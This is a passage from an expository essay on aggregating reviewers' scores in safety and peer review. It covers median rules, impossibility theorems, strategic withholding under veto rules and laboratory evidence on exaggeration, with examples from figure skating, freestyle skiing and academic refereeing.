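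A cleverer rule can't solve this problem in general. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that, if reviewers may have any preferences at all and at least three results are possible, the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships, in which one fixed reviewer decides the result regardless of what the others write. Moulin presents his theorem as a way around theirs, since he no longer requires the rule to work for every conceivable preference. Whether an organisation can use his approach depends on what happens after the scoring. Single-peaked preferences are plausible if a higher score brings steadily more effort, but less plausible if a middle score triggers a compromise that some reviewers think is worse than either extreme.

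### Several linked criteria

Many severity forms require more than one number. If the criteria are independent and reviewers judge each result separately, the organisation can take the median for each criterion. Separate medians cause problems when the numbers must be consistent with one another.

Dietrich and List give the example of three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Their estimates of output per worker are 116,000, 87,000 and 106,000 euros, and of the workforce 25, 39 and 26 million. The medians are 106,000 euros and 26 million workers, which imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros. But the experts' GDP estimates are 2,900, 3,393 and 2,756 billion, with a median of 2,900 billion. The three medians are therefore inconsistent, even though each expert's estimates are consistent. A safety team that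 asked for the number of users affected, the loss per user and the total loss could get inconsistent medians in the same way.

Dietrich and List prove that this conflict is unavoidable whenever a constraint ties three or more quantities together. In that case, no rule that is immune to manipulation can simultaneously accept every consistent set of estimates, always return a consistent set, treat all experts alike, and treat two rival sets of estimates equally when the panel splits between them. This is because an immune rule must determine each quantity using only the reports on that quantity, and the results can be inconsistent with one another.

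Medians taken separately for related quantities may not fit together, but there are two partial solutions. If a harsher reviewer is at least as harsh on every criterion, one reviewer is in the middle on all of them, so the medians fit together. Otherwise, the panel can take medians for the basic quantities and calculate the rest. Misreporting a basic quantity then never helps a reviewer who cares about that quantity, but it can help one who cares about the total. In one example, an expert believes that GDP is 2,900 billion euros and that there are 25 million workers. By claiming about 27.4 million workers, the expert makes that figure the median and raises the calculated GDP from 2,756 billion to 2,900 billion euros.

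A fixed budget is another such constraint. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) gives an example in which three people divide a budget among three projects, and each splits it equally between a different pair. If three reviewers divided 100 hours of repair time among three defects this way, each defect would get two proposals of 50 hours and one of 0. The median for each defect would be 50 hours, so the panel would allocate 150 hours, 50 more than it has.

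Scaling the medians until they add up to the budget brings back the incentive to misreport. Puppe and Rollmann describe a group of five in which one member wants a split of 20, 20 and 60. With honest reports the medians are 10, 10 and 60, which add up to 80, so scaling gives 12.5, 12.5 and 75. If this member asks for 35, 35 and 30, the medians become 10, 10 and 30, and scaling doubles them to the 20, 20 and 60 the member wanted.

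### Rankings and probabilities

Some teams rank defects from most to least urgent instead of scoring them, which makes honesty much harder to guarantee. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, assumes that a reviewer prefers whichever combined ranking disagrees with their own about the fewest pairs of items. He requires a rule to treat reviewers alike and to put one item above another if every reviewer does. No such rule is strategy-proof for five or more items and an even number of reviewers, or for four items and a number of reviewers divisible by four. A second theorem, which also covers large panels of odd size, shows that with at least four items, no strategy-proof rule always adopts the ranking that majorities support pair by pair when such a ranking exists. With three items or fewer, some rules are strategy-proof, including the Kemeny rule, which picks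 the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements in total.

The possible gains are large too. Ten items form 45 pairs, and in the worst case under the Kemeny rule, a reviewer can get at least 35 times as many pairs in the order they want by misreporting as by being honest. Under rules that award points for each position in a ranking, this ratio has no limit, because an honest reviewer may get no pairs in the desired order. The best rule that Lederer examines sorts items by the worst position any reviewer gave them, and it still allows a ratio of 8. These are worst cases, not estimates of a typical reviewer's gain, but an organisation that worries about strategic reviewers still has good reason to ask for scores instead of rankings.

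Probabilities turn out better than rankings. Suppose three reviewers each state the probability that a defect is minor, serious or catastrophic:

| | Minor | Serious | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Reviewer 2 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Reviewer 3 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Median of each column | 50% | 30% | 30% |

The medians add up to 110%. Laraki and Varloot avoid this by taking the median at each threshold. The reviewers' probabilities that the defect is *no worse than minor* are 60%, 20% and 50%, with a median of 50%. Their probabilities that it is *no worse than serious* are 90%, 70% and 50%, with a median of 70%. Subtracting gives a panel forecast of 50% minor, 20% serious and 30% catastrophic, which adds up to 100%.

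Laraki and Varloot call such a rule *level-strategy-proof*, meaning that whichever threshold matters for the decision, no reviewer can misreport to bring the panel's cumulative probability at that threshold closer to the one they want. This doesn't contradict Dietrich and List's theorem, because the only constraint on these probabilities is that they must not fall as the threshold rises, which links them only in pairs.

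Phantoms also affect the panel's forecast. Suppose three of five reviewers are certain that a defect is minor and two are certain that it is catastrophic. The plain median gives a forecast of 100% minor. Evenly spread phantoms give 60% minor and 40% catastrophic, which is surely a more useful warning.

### What the median costs

The same problem affects ordinary scores. In *Approval-rating systems that never reward insincerity*, LeGrand and Cytron observe that the median can ignore almost half the voters, which they call majority tyranny. In safety work, the minority may be the only people who examined the faulty part.

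The median uses the order of the scores and ignores the distances between them. This helps when the scale is a set of labels such as "minor", "major" and "critical", because nobody has to decide how many "minor" ratings equal a "major" one. Dietrich and List point out that the average of several estimates of an earthquake's severity depends on whether the scale is linear or logarithmic, while the median doesn't.

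If the distances between scores are meaningful, however, the median wastes evidence by ignoring them. Caragiannis and colleagues note that when honest scores scatter around the true severity in a bell curve, the median's mean squared error is about π/2 times that of the mean. A large panel therefore needs about 57% more reviewers to be as accurate with the median as with the mean. This comparison favours the mean because it assumes that reviewers are honest under both rules. But in *Continuous decisions by a committee*, Rosar (2015) finds that the mean can do better even when reviewers are strategic, so the honesty gained by using the median is not always worth the information it discards. In Rosar's model, committee members hold different private information, and what each wants may depend on what the others know. If the information is uniformly distributed and the organiser chooses the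 permitted range of scores well, averaging serves the group better than the median for any number of members.

Like a trimmed mean, the median has equilibria in which everyone reports the same wrong number. *Secure Implementation* (Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato, 2003) describes three voters who prefer the low, middle and high options respectively. Honest votes select the middle option, but three votes for "high" are also a Nash equilibrium.

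These equilibria are fragile, since an honest vote does no harm and would help the voter if one other voter switched. Saijo and colleagues still take them seriously, partly because few people reported their true values in experiments with other strategy-proof procedures, including some auctions. For a review panel, the most likely danger is copying. A reviewer who sees that colleagues have all written 3 may well write 3 too, since a different score wouldn't change the median and might require an explanation. Reviewers never gain by lying under the median, but they also gain nothing from honesty when their scores can't change the result. For example, the reviewer who wants 9 in the panel of five gets 7 whether they write 7, 9 or 10.

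### The preferred result is not the believed severity

The theorem's most important limit is its definition of honesty. Moulin's reviewers report their "peak", the result they like best. LeGrand and Cytron likewise define a voter's sincere rating as the one the voter would impose as a dictator. Neither definition refers to what the reviewer believes about the problem itself. By this standard, a reviewer who thinks a defect is a 4 but always wants the release blocked is honest in writing 10.

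The median gives some protection against a minority of reviewers with a stake in the outcome, but none against a majority. Suppose five reviewers believe the severity is 5, 6.5, 7, 8 and 9, so honest scores would give a median of 7. If only the reviewer who believes 5 wants the result to be 10 and reports 10, the median rises to 8. If the reviewer who believes 6.5 does the same, it rises to 9. Once the reviewer who believes 7 joins them, the median is 10.

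No other way of combining the scores would remove the problem. One reviewer may want a combined score of 10 because the defect looks catastrophic, while another thinks it is a 4 but wants a 10 anyway. If both care only about the combined score and rank the possible results in the same order, the same report is best for both under any rule. An organisation that wants to know what reviewers believe has to change something besides the formula. It can choose reviewers with no stake in the result, as a conference does when it keeps referees away from their rivals' papers, or it can make reviewers' rewards depend on how severe the problem turns out to be.

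## What happens when a single flag is enough to block?

A reviewer with a stake in the result can do the most damage under a rule that lets any single reviewer decide the outcome. In many safety procedures, one serious rating stops the release even if the rest of the panel disagrees. The equivalent rule on a numerical scale takes the most severe rating as the panel's score.

### The harshest reviewer decides

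Taking the highest score is the same as taking a median with all *n* − 1 phantoms at the top of the scale. They fill the top places in the list, which leaves the highest real report in the middle. For the five reviewers who want 5, 6.5, 7, 8 and 9, the list is 5, 6.5, 7, 8, **9**, 10, 10, 10, 10.

The rule is therefore strategy-proof by Moulin's theorem, so nobody on this panel gains by inflating. The reviewer who wants 9 already gets it. The other four want a lower result, but their scores can only raise it or leave it unchanged. Ana had to write 10 to get a 6 under the mean, but under this rule she gets a 6 by writing 6 if her colleagues both write 4.

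A yes-or-no veto is just as safe from exaggeration if reviewers say directly whether they would block the release, but less safe if they rate severity and the organisation blocks anything rated 8 or above. A reviewer who thinks a defect is a 6, and that a 6 is bad enough to block, then has to rate it at least 8 to block the release. The reviewer disagrees with the organisation about where the threshold should be, but can act on that only by misstating the severity.

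The rule's drawback is that the harshest reviewer decides alone. If four reviewers report a 4 and the fifth reports a 9 because they want that result for private reasons, the result is 9, whereas the median would be 4. Honest mistakes also accumulate. If each reviewer independently has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless release, a panel of ten will block 40% of harmless releases and a panel of twenty will block 64%.

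### Why a reviewer might withhold a flag

So far, each reviewer has known which result they want. Often, though, reviewers share the goal of blocking the release if the defect is real and letting it through if not, and differ only in the evidence they have seen. Even then, honest reporting can fail, as Austen-Smith and Banks showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996). The Condorcet jury theorem holds that a majority is more likely than any single member to pick the better of two options. Most proofs had assumed that people vote according to their own evidence. In Austen-Smith and Banks's model, voting this way is not a Nash equilibrium, even though every voter wants the better option to win.

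A vote matters only when it is pivotal, and its being pivotal is evidence about what the other members saw. Li and Suen (2009) explain in their survey *Decision-Making in Committees* that a rational member has to combine that evidence with their own.

Suppose a defect is equally likely to be real or harmless. Three reviewers inspect it independently. Each is right 80% of the time and considers a missed defect and a false alarm equally bad. One reviewer, Ana, sees a problem. Based on her evidence alone, there is an 80% chance that the defect is real.

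If either of her colleagues raises a flag, the release stops whatever Ana does. Her flag matters only if neither of them does, and if they are honest, that means they both saw nothing. The probability that Ana sees a problem and the other two see nothing is

- 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032 if the defect is real
- 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128 if it is harmless

The second number is four times the first, so in the only situation where Ana's flag changes the outcome, the defect has a 20% chance of being real. She therefore does better to withhold the flag. This is understatement, because she believes the defect is probably real but reports nothing. It doesn't contradict Moulin's theorem, which assumes that reviewers know what result they want, because what Ana wants depends on what her colleagues saw.

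The three reviewers can't all stay silent, however. If the other two never flagged anything, their silence would tell Ana nothing, and she should act on her 80%. The symmetric equilibrium lies in between. Let *f* be the probability that a reviewer who sees a problem flags it. Ana is indifferent between flagging and staying silent when

0.8(1 − 0.8*f*)² = 0.2(1 − 0.2*f*)²

This gives *f* = 5/7, so reviewers keep quiet about 29% of the problems they see.

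Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer worked out this kind of equilibrium in 1998 for juries that must be unanimous to convict, just as the review panel must be unanimous to approve a release. In their model, a juror whose evidence points to innocence sometimes votes "guilty" for the same reason that Ana stays silent. The table applies their reasoning to the review panel.

| Panel and rule | Real defects missed | Harmless releases blocked |
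|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 20% |
| Three reviewers, one flag blocks, all honest | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Three reviewers, one flag blocks, strategic | 7.9% | 37.0% |
| Ten reviewers, one flag blocks, strategic | 13.5% | 37.2% |
| Three reviewers, two flags block | 10.4% | 10.4% |

If reviewers flag honestly, the veto misses almost no defects, but it blocks nearly half of all harmless releases. Because the panel considers both errors equally bad, it would do better with a single reviewer. Ana's silence sensibly corrects for an oversensitive rule, but it makes missed defects about ten times as common. Adding reviewers makes them more common still. In a panel of ten, each reviewer fails to report 77% of the problems they see, and in very large panels the share of real defects missed approaches 16%.

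Requiring two flags out of three removes the incentive to stay silent. Ana's flag then changes the outcome only when one colleague saw a problem and the other didn't. Their evidence cancels out, which leaves her own 80%, so she flags.

### Jurors in the laboratory

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested whether people really reason like this. One jar held seven red balls and three blue, and another held seven blue and three red. The experimenters picked a jar at random, each member of a group privately drew a ball from it, and the group voted on which jar it was. Everyone earned more if the group was right. Under the unanimity rule, the group's answer was "red" only if every member voted red, so a single blue vote, like a single flag, was enough to block it.

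In equilibrium, people who draw a blue ball should vote red, against their own evidence, 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% of the time in groups of six. In the experiment they did so 36% and 48% of the time, a much smaller increase than the theory predicts.

The group decisions fit the theory less well. For groups of six, it predicts that unanimity will wrongly produce "red" 19% of the time, compared with 7% under majority rule. A wrong "red" corresponds to missing a defect or convicting an innocent defendant. Guarnaschelli and colleagues instead found fewer such errors under unanimity than under majority rule, largely because people with blue balls voted red less often than predicted. If they vote red 48% of the time instead of 65%, the predicted error under unanimity falls from 19% to about 7%, even if everyone with a red ball votes red. It falls further if some people with red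 balls vote blue by mistake, since one blue vote is enough to block a red decision. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could account for both the individual votes and the group decisions with a model in which people make errors, and make them more often when they lose less by making them.

The experiment supports the claim that people withhold flags for strategic reasons, but it gives much less support to the claim that a veto will therefore miss more defects than a majority vote. When a rule needs six people to agree, a few people who don't follow the theory can easily change the outcome, and real panels surely include such people.

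Discussion before the vote also weakens the case for silence. In some rounds the groups first held a non-binding straw poll, and most people voted in it as their ball suggested. If Ana's panel did this, all three reviewers would learn how many of them had seen a problem. The defect is 80% likely to be real if two of the three saw it and 20% likely if only one did, so reviewers who weigh the two errors alike would then agree on what to do. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds discussion of this kind to the jury model and shows that honest voting is again an equilibrium under some conditions.

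Coughlan also considers mistrials. In many real juries, a split may lead to a new trial, so one dissenter doesn't secure an acquittal. A review panel could copy this by blocking a release only if everyone flags it, approving it only if nobody does, and sending split cases to a second panel. Ana's flag would then also matter when both her colleagues had seen a problem, which gives her a reason to report what she saw.

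Merely letting reviewers see earlier votes is a weaker remedy. According to *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, Dekel and Piccione (2000) showed that the troubling predictions about unanimity also hold when jurors vote one after another.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Ana's panel treated the two errors as equally bad, but few safety teams would. If a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile whenever the probability of a real defect is above 1/(*k* + 1). For *k* = 4 this threshold is 20%, the same probability Ana arrived at, so she flags honestly if a miss is more than four times as bad.

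The size of the panel still matters. Suppose *k* is 19, which puts the threshold at 5%. If Ana's colleagues flag honestly, the probability that the defect is real when her flag is pivotal is 20% in a panel of three, 6% with four and 1.5% with five. Honest flagging is therefore an equilibrium with three or four reviewers, but with five, reviewers again have a reason to stay silent.

These calculations assume that reviewers care about the panel's decision. If an employer instead blames each reviewer personally for approving a real defect, even when a colleague's flag stopped the release, reviewers have no reason to consider whether their own flag will decide the outcome. They compare only their own estimate that the defect is real with the 5% threshold. A reviewer who has looked for the defect and seen nothing still puts that chance at 20%, so they flag every release and their flags no longer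 contain any information. Credit rating agencies may be a real example, since greater legal liability gave them a similar reason to err on the harsh side.

### How readers discount inflated reports

A fixed rule acts on every flag, but a manager who reads the reports can learn to take some of them less seriously. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this situation with one informed sender and one receiver who decides what to do. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

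Suppose a defect's severity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The manager wants a response that matches the severity, and the reviewer always wants a response one point higher. If the manager believed exact scores, the reviewer would add a point to each. If the manager then subtracted a point, the reviewer would add two, and any other fixed discount would fail in the same way.

A reviewer can report honestly using two broad categories, "minor" for a severity below 3 and "serious" for one above 3. The manager responds to each with the average of its range, 1.5 or 6.5. A reviewer who sees a severity of exactly 3 wants a response of 4, which is 2.5 points from both. Below 3, the reviewer prefers the response to "minor" because "serious" would produce too large a response. With this one-point bias, no equilibrium has three categories. Once the bias reaches 2.5 points, even two are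 impossible, and the manager learns nothing from the report.

The reviewer loses from this too. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on this model show that both sides lose equally from the uncertainty left after the message when losses grow with the square of the error. Before seeing the defect, the reviewer would prefer to commit to reporting its severity exactly, but after seeing it, they have a reason to break that commitment.

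Kawamura (2008), in *Communication for Public Goods*, extends the model to many reporters and a decision maker who wants the average of their preferred results. Even reporters with no bias towards high or low results have the usual reason to exaggerate under averaging, and the decision maker knows it. In equilibrium, moderate messages are precise, but extreme ones are vague because people with fairly ordinary views send them too.

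Kawamura's formulas show how vague the labels become. Suppose reviewers choose among five labels from "harmless" to "critical", and their preferred results are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The two end labels cover 83% of the range with two reviewers and 97% with ten. With ten, "critical" covers everything above about 5.1, so a manager should read it as roughly a 7.6, and the three middle labels share the range between 4.9 and 5.1.

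If reviewers can say only "above 5" or "below 5", they cannot exaggerate how strongly they feel. Kawamura proves that using these two messages honestly is an equilibrium for any number of reporters, and finds that a finer scale adds less information as the number of reporters grows. Li, Rosen and Suen (2001), in *Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees*, similarly conclude that when committee members have conflicting interests, voting loses detail but limits manipulation and lets members share some of what they know. Both results favour asking a large panel for simple flags, but neither justifies letting one flag decide.

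Even a simple flag can be nearly worthless if the reviewer is strongly biased. In one of Kawamura's examples, rescaled to 0–10, a reviewer in a group of six wants a result 4.2 points higher than the evidence warrants. In equilibrium, this reviewer flags everything above about 0.4, so the manager learns almost nothing from a flag, although the rare case the reviewer lets through is almost certainly harmless.

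## Do people exaggerate when they know the rule, and does hiding it help?

The theory describes reviewers who work out their best reply and act on it. To see how many people do this, experimenters give each participant a number and pay them more the closer the group's result comes to it. The number is the participant's preferred result, so experimenters know exactly how far each report departs from it. Participants have no defect to judge, so an "honest" report is one that matches the number.

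### Averaging in the laboratory

In *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018) had groups of 21 people report numbers from 0 to 20 and took the mean of the reports. Each person had their own number and earned 20 points minus the distance between it and the mean. In equilibrium, everyone whose own number is below 10 reports 0 and everyone whose own number is above 10 reports 20. Over 25 rounds, about 44% of reports matched this and about 9% were honest. People exaggerated even though they had little to gain, since one report could move the mean by less than a point, which was worth at most 14 cents.

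Participants near the ends of the scale exaggerated most. Those within three points of an end went all the way to it 58% of the time, compared with 23% for those within two points of the middle. The two groups did not differ in what they expected the others to do, so a likelier reason is that the best report is harder to work out from the middle. Someone with a 2 who expects a mean of 10 only has to lower their report to 0, while someone with a 9 has to realise that a one-point gap calls for lowering theirs by nine points.

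Puppe and Rollmann ran a laboratory experiment in which the best reply was even harder to work out. Their 120 students, in fixed groups of five, divided 100 units of money among three projects. A participant earned 2 euros in a round if the group's budget matched their own preferred split, but only 1.05 euros if the two differed by a total of 4 units. Half the groups used the mean and half used medians scaled to fit the budget. Each group played five rounds per set of preferences without knowing what the others wanted, and later three rounds knowing it.

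Under the mean, fewer than 6% of reports were honest when honesty was not the best strategy. About 36% matched the equilibrium exactly, which usually meant putting all 100 units on one's favourite project. One of the four sets of preferences was an exception. A participant who wanted a split of 15, 30 and 55 should have put everything on the second project, because three others would already be putting everything on the third. Only 11% of reports matched the equilibrium with these preferences. People were much less successful at exaggerating when they had to calculate which project to back than when they could simply back their favourite.

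*Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting* (Marchese and Montefiori, 2011), the earliest experiment on averaging, found milder exaggeration, with results between the honest mean and the strategic one. Participants come closer to the strategic prediction when they can watch one another. Louis and colleagues gave 135 students up to 80 rounds of practice in groups of five. The groups chose a whole number from 1 to 100 by taking the mean, trimmed mean or median of their members' reports, and each member earned 100 points minus the distance between the result and their own number. For a little over 20 seconds, everyone could see all five reports on a screen and change their own.

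| Average distance, in points | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a member's report to their preferred result | 20.3 | 19.5 | 12.5 |
| The same, for the member in the middle | 17.0 | 14.3 | 2.8 |
| The same, for the two members at the ends | 18.7 | 16.8 | 18.6 |
| From the group's result to the equilibrium | 4.6 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| From the group's result to the honest result | 8.5 | 9.4 | 2.3 |

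Trimming hardly reduced exaggeration overall, as the theory predicts. Under both kinds of mean, the groups' results were much closer to the equilibrium than to the honest result. A weighted average of the equilibrium and the honest result, with 77% weight on the equilibrium, described them well. This strongly supports the theory, but the conditions were favorable because participants knew everyone's preferences, saw every report and had plenty of practice.

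### Dishonesty that gains nothing

Under the median, the middle member reported nearly honestly, but the members at the ends gave reports about as far from their preferred results as under the mean, although exaggerating gained them nothing. In the experiment by De Sinopoli and colleagues, another 84 people used the median. Only 20% of their reports were honest, and that share did not rise with experience.

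Puppe and Rollmann found almost the same share, 19%, under their scaled medians. In two of the four sets of preferences, one participant could have gained by a particular false report, but nobody found it. Most false reports did not hurt the person who made them. About 60% of all reports, honest or not, did as well for the participant as any report could have if everyone else had been honest. When participants knew one another's preferences, pivotal participants were honest 42% of the time and the others 19%. Block's 2014 doctoral thesis, which compared the mean and the median on a single scale, had already found that many people who are not pivotal misreport for no gain.

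Some participants told Puppe and Rollmann that they misreported to "irritate the others". Others may have followed a rule of thumb. In the median groups of De Sinopoli and colleagues, about half or more of the reports in the rounds with fixed numbers were dishonest but on the same side of the last result as the person's own number. This habit works under the mean and does no harm under the median as long as the people in the middle stay honest. In these larger groups, the people in the middle were often dishonest too, and the median kept shifting from round to round instead of settling near 10.

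These findings weaken the case for the median, but it still led to better outcomes than the mean. Puppe and Rollmann's participants earned about 39 cents a round under the scaled medians and 33 under the mean. When everyone's preferences were known, 35% of the budgets chosen by averaging could have been changed to make someone better off without making anyone worse off, compared with 11% under the medians. But the individual scores are less trustworthy than the combined result. A manager who takes the median and then reads the separate scores to see how worried each reviewer is may see numbers that the reviewers did not mean.

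### Less strategy outside the laboratory

Laboratory participants have little to think about except their payoff, so Puppe and Rollmann (2022), in *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, ran a real vote. They invited 510 students, in groups of 17, to vote on how to split a 100-euro donation from each group between a campus bicycle workshop and a campus garden. Half the groups used the mean of the votes and half used the median. Of the students invited, 140 voted.

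The votes did not differ detectably between the two rules. Of the voters, 5 of 74 under the mean and 6 of 66 under the median said that they had not voted for the split they really wanted. Most students in the mean groups overestimated how much their vote would count, so feeling powerless does not explain why they held back. But they voted only once, saw nobody else's vote and had no money of their own at stake. People may also be reluctant to admit to strategic voting, and the experimenters had no other way to learn what each voter wanted.

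A reviewer with no stake who scores one case for a panel of strangers resembles these students more than the laboratory participants. But reviewers who sit on the same panel every month and compete for the same engineers have the stakes and practice that made the laboratory groups strategic.

### Hiding the other scores

The students in the real vote may have voted honestly because they knew so little. Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, tested this with a vote among three people. Each person gave 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to four options, and the option with the most points won. One of the three, the informed voter, knew what the other two wanted.

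If all three voted honestly, the informed voter's second choice won with 10 points, against 9 for their first choice and 8 for their third. By ranking the second choice last, the informed voter could make the first choice win by 9 points to 8 and earn 14 units of experimental money instead of 9. In two versions of the experiment that differed in the other voters' payoffs, only 11% and 17% of informed voters did this. When informed voters could also see the other two's votes before voting, 50% and 52% of those who had such an opportunity took it.

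Caution explains much of the difference. The manipulation wins by a single point, so an unexpected vote from either colleague could make the third choice win, which paid the informed voter only 3. If that were the only way to fail, the manipulation would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 55%. But hiding the votes did not make people honest. Nearly half of the informed voters who could not see the votes still misreported, but to avoid a bad result rather than to get the best one. They moved their second choice to the top, which gave it a safe lead of three points.

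Across all the versions, 31% of informed voters' rankings were honest. In a later experiment where nobody knew anyone else's preferences, 81% of people in the same position were honest. They were restrained by not knowing what their colleagues wanted, and a review panel can rarely keep people who work together ignorant of each other's preferences for long.

In 2011 Vincent Conitzer, Toby Walsh and Lirong Xia studied when a voter with limited information has a *safe* lie, a false vote that never turns out worse for the voter than an honest one and sometimes turns out better. They proved that under many common voting rules, a voter who knows nothing about the other votes has no safe lie. If the voter has partial information, finding one can be computationally hard.

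Such results protect a panel only from reviewers who need to be certain that exaggerating won't backfire. Suppose a reviewer on a panel of five wants a mean of 7 and knows nothing about the other four scores. Writing 10 could backfire, since the others might average 7 already, but it would raise the mean by only 0.6 compared with an honest 7. Whenever the others average less than about 6.6, writing 10 brings the mean closer to 7 than an honest score would. A reviewer who thinks colleagues are usually more lenient will therefore gladly write 10.

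The experiment by De Sinopoli and colleagues confirms that a reviewer needs to know little to exaggerate when scores are averaged. Participants in half of the groups knew that each number from 0 to 20 belonged to exactly one person. Those in the other half knew only that the numbers were random and might repeat. The share of strategic reports was 44.4% in the first half and 44.0% in the second.

Announcing past results made a much larger difference. In the first five rounds, when nobody learned the results, about a quarter of reports were strategic. After the experimenters began to announce each result, the share among participants who did not know the others' numbers rose from 30% to 51% within the next five rounds. It fell back when participants received new numbers, so some had learned what worked in one position without learning why. A reviewer who always argues for the same product will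 probably learn faster than one whose interests change from case to case.

Past results are so useful because they reveal the total of the hidden scores. If *n* people's scores have a mean of *y* and one person reported *r*, the others' scores must add up to *ny* − *r*. Ana reported 6 and the mean was 14/3, so she can work out that her two colleagues' scores add up to 8. In Puppe and Rollmann's mean groups, 47% of reports after the first round were best replies to the previous round. Honest reports fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth, even though participants did not know one another's preferences and never saw one another's reports.

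Hiding scores until everyone has submitted is therefore worth doing, because it stops reviewers from adjusting their scores to the case in front of them. But it will not stop a regular panel from exaggerating when scores are averaged.

### Hiding the rule

Participants in all of these experiments knew the rule, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about hiding it. Hiding it probably wouldn't work for long, though. If reviewers can see the scores and the result, a single case may reveal the rule. For example, Ana's 10 led to a 6 under the mean but a 4 under the median.

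A reviewer who sees only the results and their own scores needs more cases. On a panel of five, changing one score from 0 to 10 raises the mean by 2 points. If results for similar cases otherwise have a standard deviation of 2 points, a reviewer who gives a 0 to sixteen of them and a 10 to another sixteen can expect the difference in mean results to be nearly three times its standard error. Few reviewers would run such a crude test on purpose, but members of a panel that scores hundreds of cases a year have many chances to notice how their scores affect the results.

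Secrecy also wastes the main advantage of the median, because reviewers who wrongly guess that the organisation averages their scores may exaggerate as much as they would under a real mean. An organisation with a strategy-proof rule should announce it and explain why exaggeration won't help. One with a manipulable rule can expect secrecy to delay exaggeration at most, and a secret formula prevents the people whose work is under review from checking the result.

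### Hiding the reviewer's name

Figure skating tried a different kind of secrecy, concealing which judge had given which mark. Until 2002, this was public, and a majority of the judges decided each skater's place. A lone biased judge has little influence under such a rule, which makes an ally on the panel valuable. The International Skating Union made the marks anonymous after vote-trading scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Olympics. Zitzewitz (2014), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, explains that the aim was to disrupt collusion. Anonymous marks make it harder for a judge who trades votes to check that the partner kept the bargain, but they also prevent journalists and researchers from checking whether a judge is biased.

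Zitzewitz compared 16 competitions from 2000 to 2002 with 23 from 2002 to 2004. He could no longer match marks to judges, but he could still measure how much better skaters did when a judge from their own country sat on the panel. This advantage reflects both the judge's own favouritism and any votes the judge obtained from others. It rose after the reform. The union made several changes at once, so the comparison cannot show that anonymity caused the rise, but it provides no evidence that anonymity achieved its purpose. Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity* reports that Zitzewitz recommended publishing each judge's marks again. The union ended anonymous judging in 2016.

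Freestyle skiing is a useful comparison because its scoring rule changed while judges' names and scores stayed public. In *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) studied 29,383 scores from halfpipe competitions, where judges rate each run from 0 to 100. Until the 2018/19 season, the result was the mean of five scores. After that, panels usually had six judges and dropped the highest and lowest scores. A judge who favours a compatriot understates the faults in the run. Before the change, judges gave compatriots 0.43 points more than the rest of the panel did in men's events and 0.58 more in women's. Afterwards, they gave 0.10 points less in men's events and 0.21 more in women's. When Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski accounted for differences between runs and between judges, the favouritism was statistically significant before the change but generally not after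 it.

The equilibrium theory of trimmed means does not predict this improvement, and the laboratory groups showed little sign of it. Krumer and colleagues suggest that reputation may explain the difference. The official results cross out the dropped scores, so everybody can see whose score was most extreme. This gives judges who want to look fair a reason to stay within the range of the others, a reason laboratory participants did not have. Larger panels and a later automatic alert for unusually large gaps between scores may also have contributed. However, the scores for a given run did not move closer together once the alert was in use, so judges do not seem to have simply started copying one another.

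Publishing reviewers' names can make some distortions worse, such as inflation by reviewers who fear blame for missing a defect. One compromise is to hide names from the other reviewers, so that they cannot easily enforce a trade, while an independent checker keeps the full record. Yale statistician John Emerson similarly proposed a review committee with statistical expertise for skating.

Such a record helps only if the people who choose the reviewers want unbiased ones. Olympic judges with a record of favouring their own country were less likely to be chosen in ski jumping, where a central body picked the judges, and more likely to be chosen in figure skating, where national federations picked them.

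## Do academic reviewers mark down their competitors?

Unlike a skating judge who favours a compatriot, academic reviewers often have a personal stake in the result, because many of them have submitted papers to the conference they review for. In *Manipulation and peer mechanisms*, Olckers and Walsh discuss arrangements like this, in which the competitors for a prize also determine who wins it. When places are limited, reviewers can improve their own papers' standing by finding grave faults in other people's.

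Academic scores usually measure quality, so a low score means high severity. Suppose a conference has one place left and Ana's paper has a median score of 6 out of 10. She reviews a rival paper that she thinks deserves a 7, and the other two reviewers give it a 5 and an 8. If she gives it a 7, its median is 7 and it is accepted. If she gives it a 0, its median falls to 5 and her paper is accepted instead.

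The median doesn't remove this incentive, because Ana wants the rival to get the lowest score on the form. The median protects the rival if the other two reviewers both rate it highly, since two 8s would make its median 8 whatever she wrote. But reviewers often disagree, and one harsh review can then work almost like a veto. Stefano Balietti, who ran the best-known experiment on this question, writes in The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair* that editors of high-profile journals usually reject a paper when its reviewers disagree.

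How much Ana can gain depends on the size of the competition. If each paper's score depends only on its own reviews, a reviewer who marks down six papers raises their own paper by at most six places. Among 900 submissions, only authors whose papers are within six places below the cut-off could benefit, which is fewer than 1% of them. In a grant round where 20 applicants each review four proposals, as many as a fifth could benefit.

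### The art exhibition experiment

Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, simulated academic publishing in a laboratory with 144 participants. In each round, participants drew an image on a computer, submitted it to one of several exhibitions and scored three other people's images from 0 to 10. Artists and reviewers didn't know each other's identities. Images with high scores went on display and earned their artists money.

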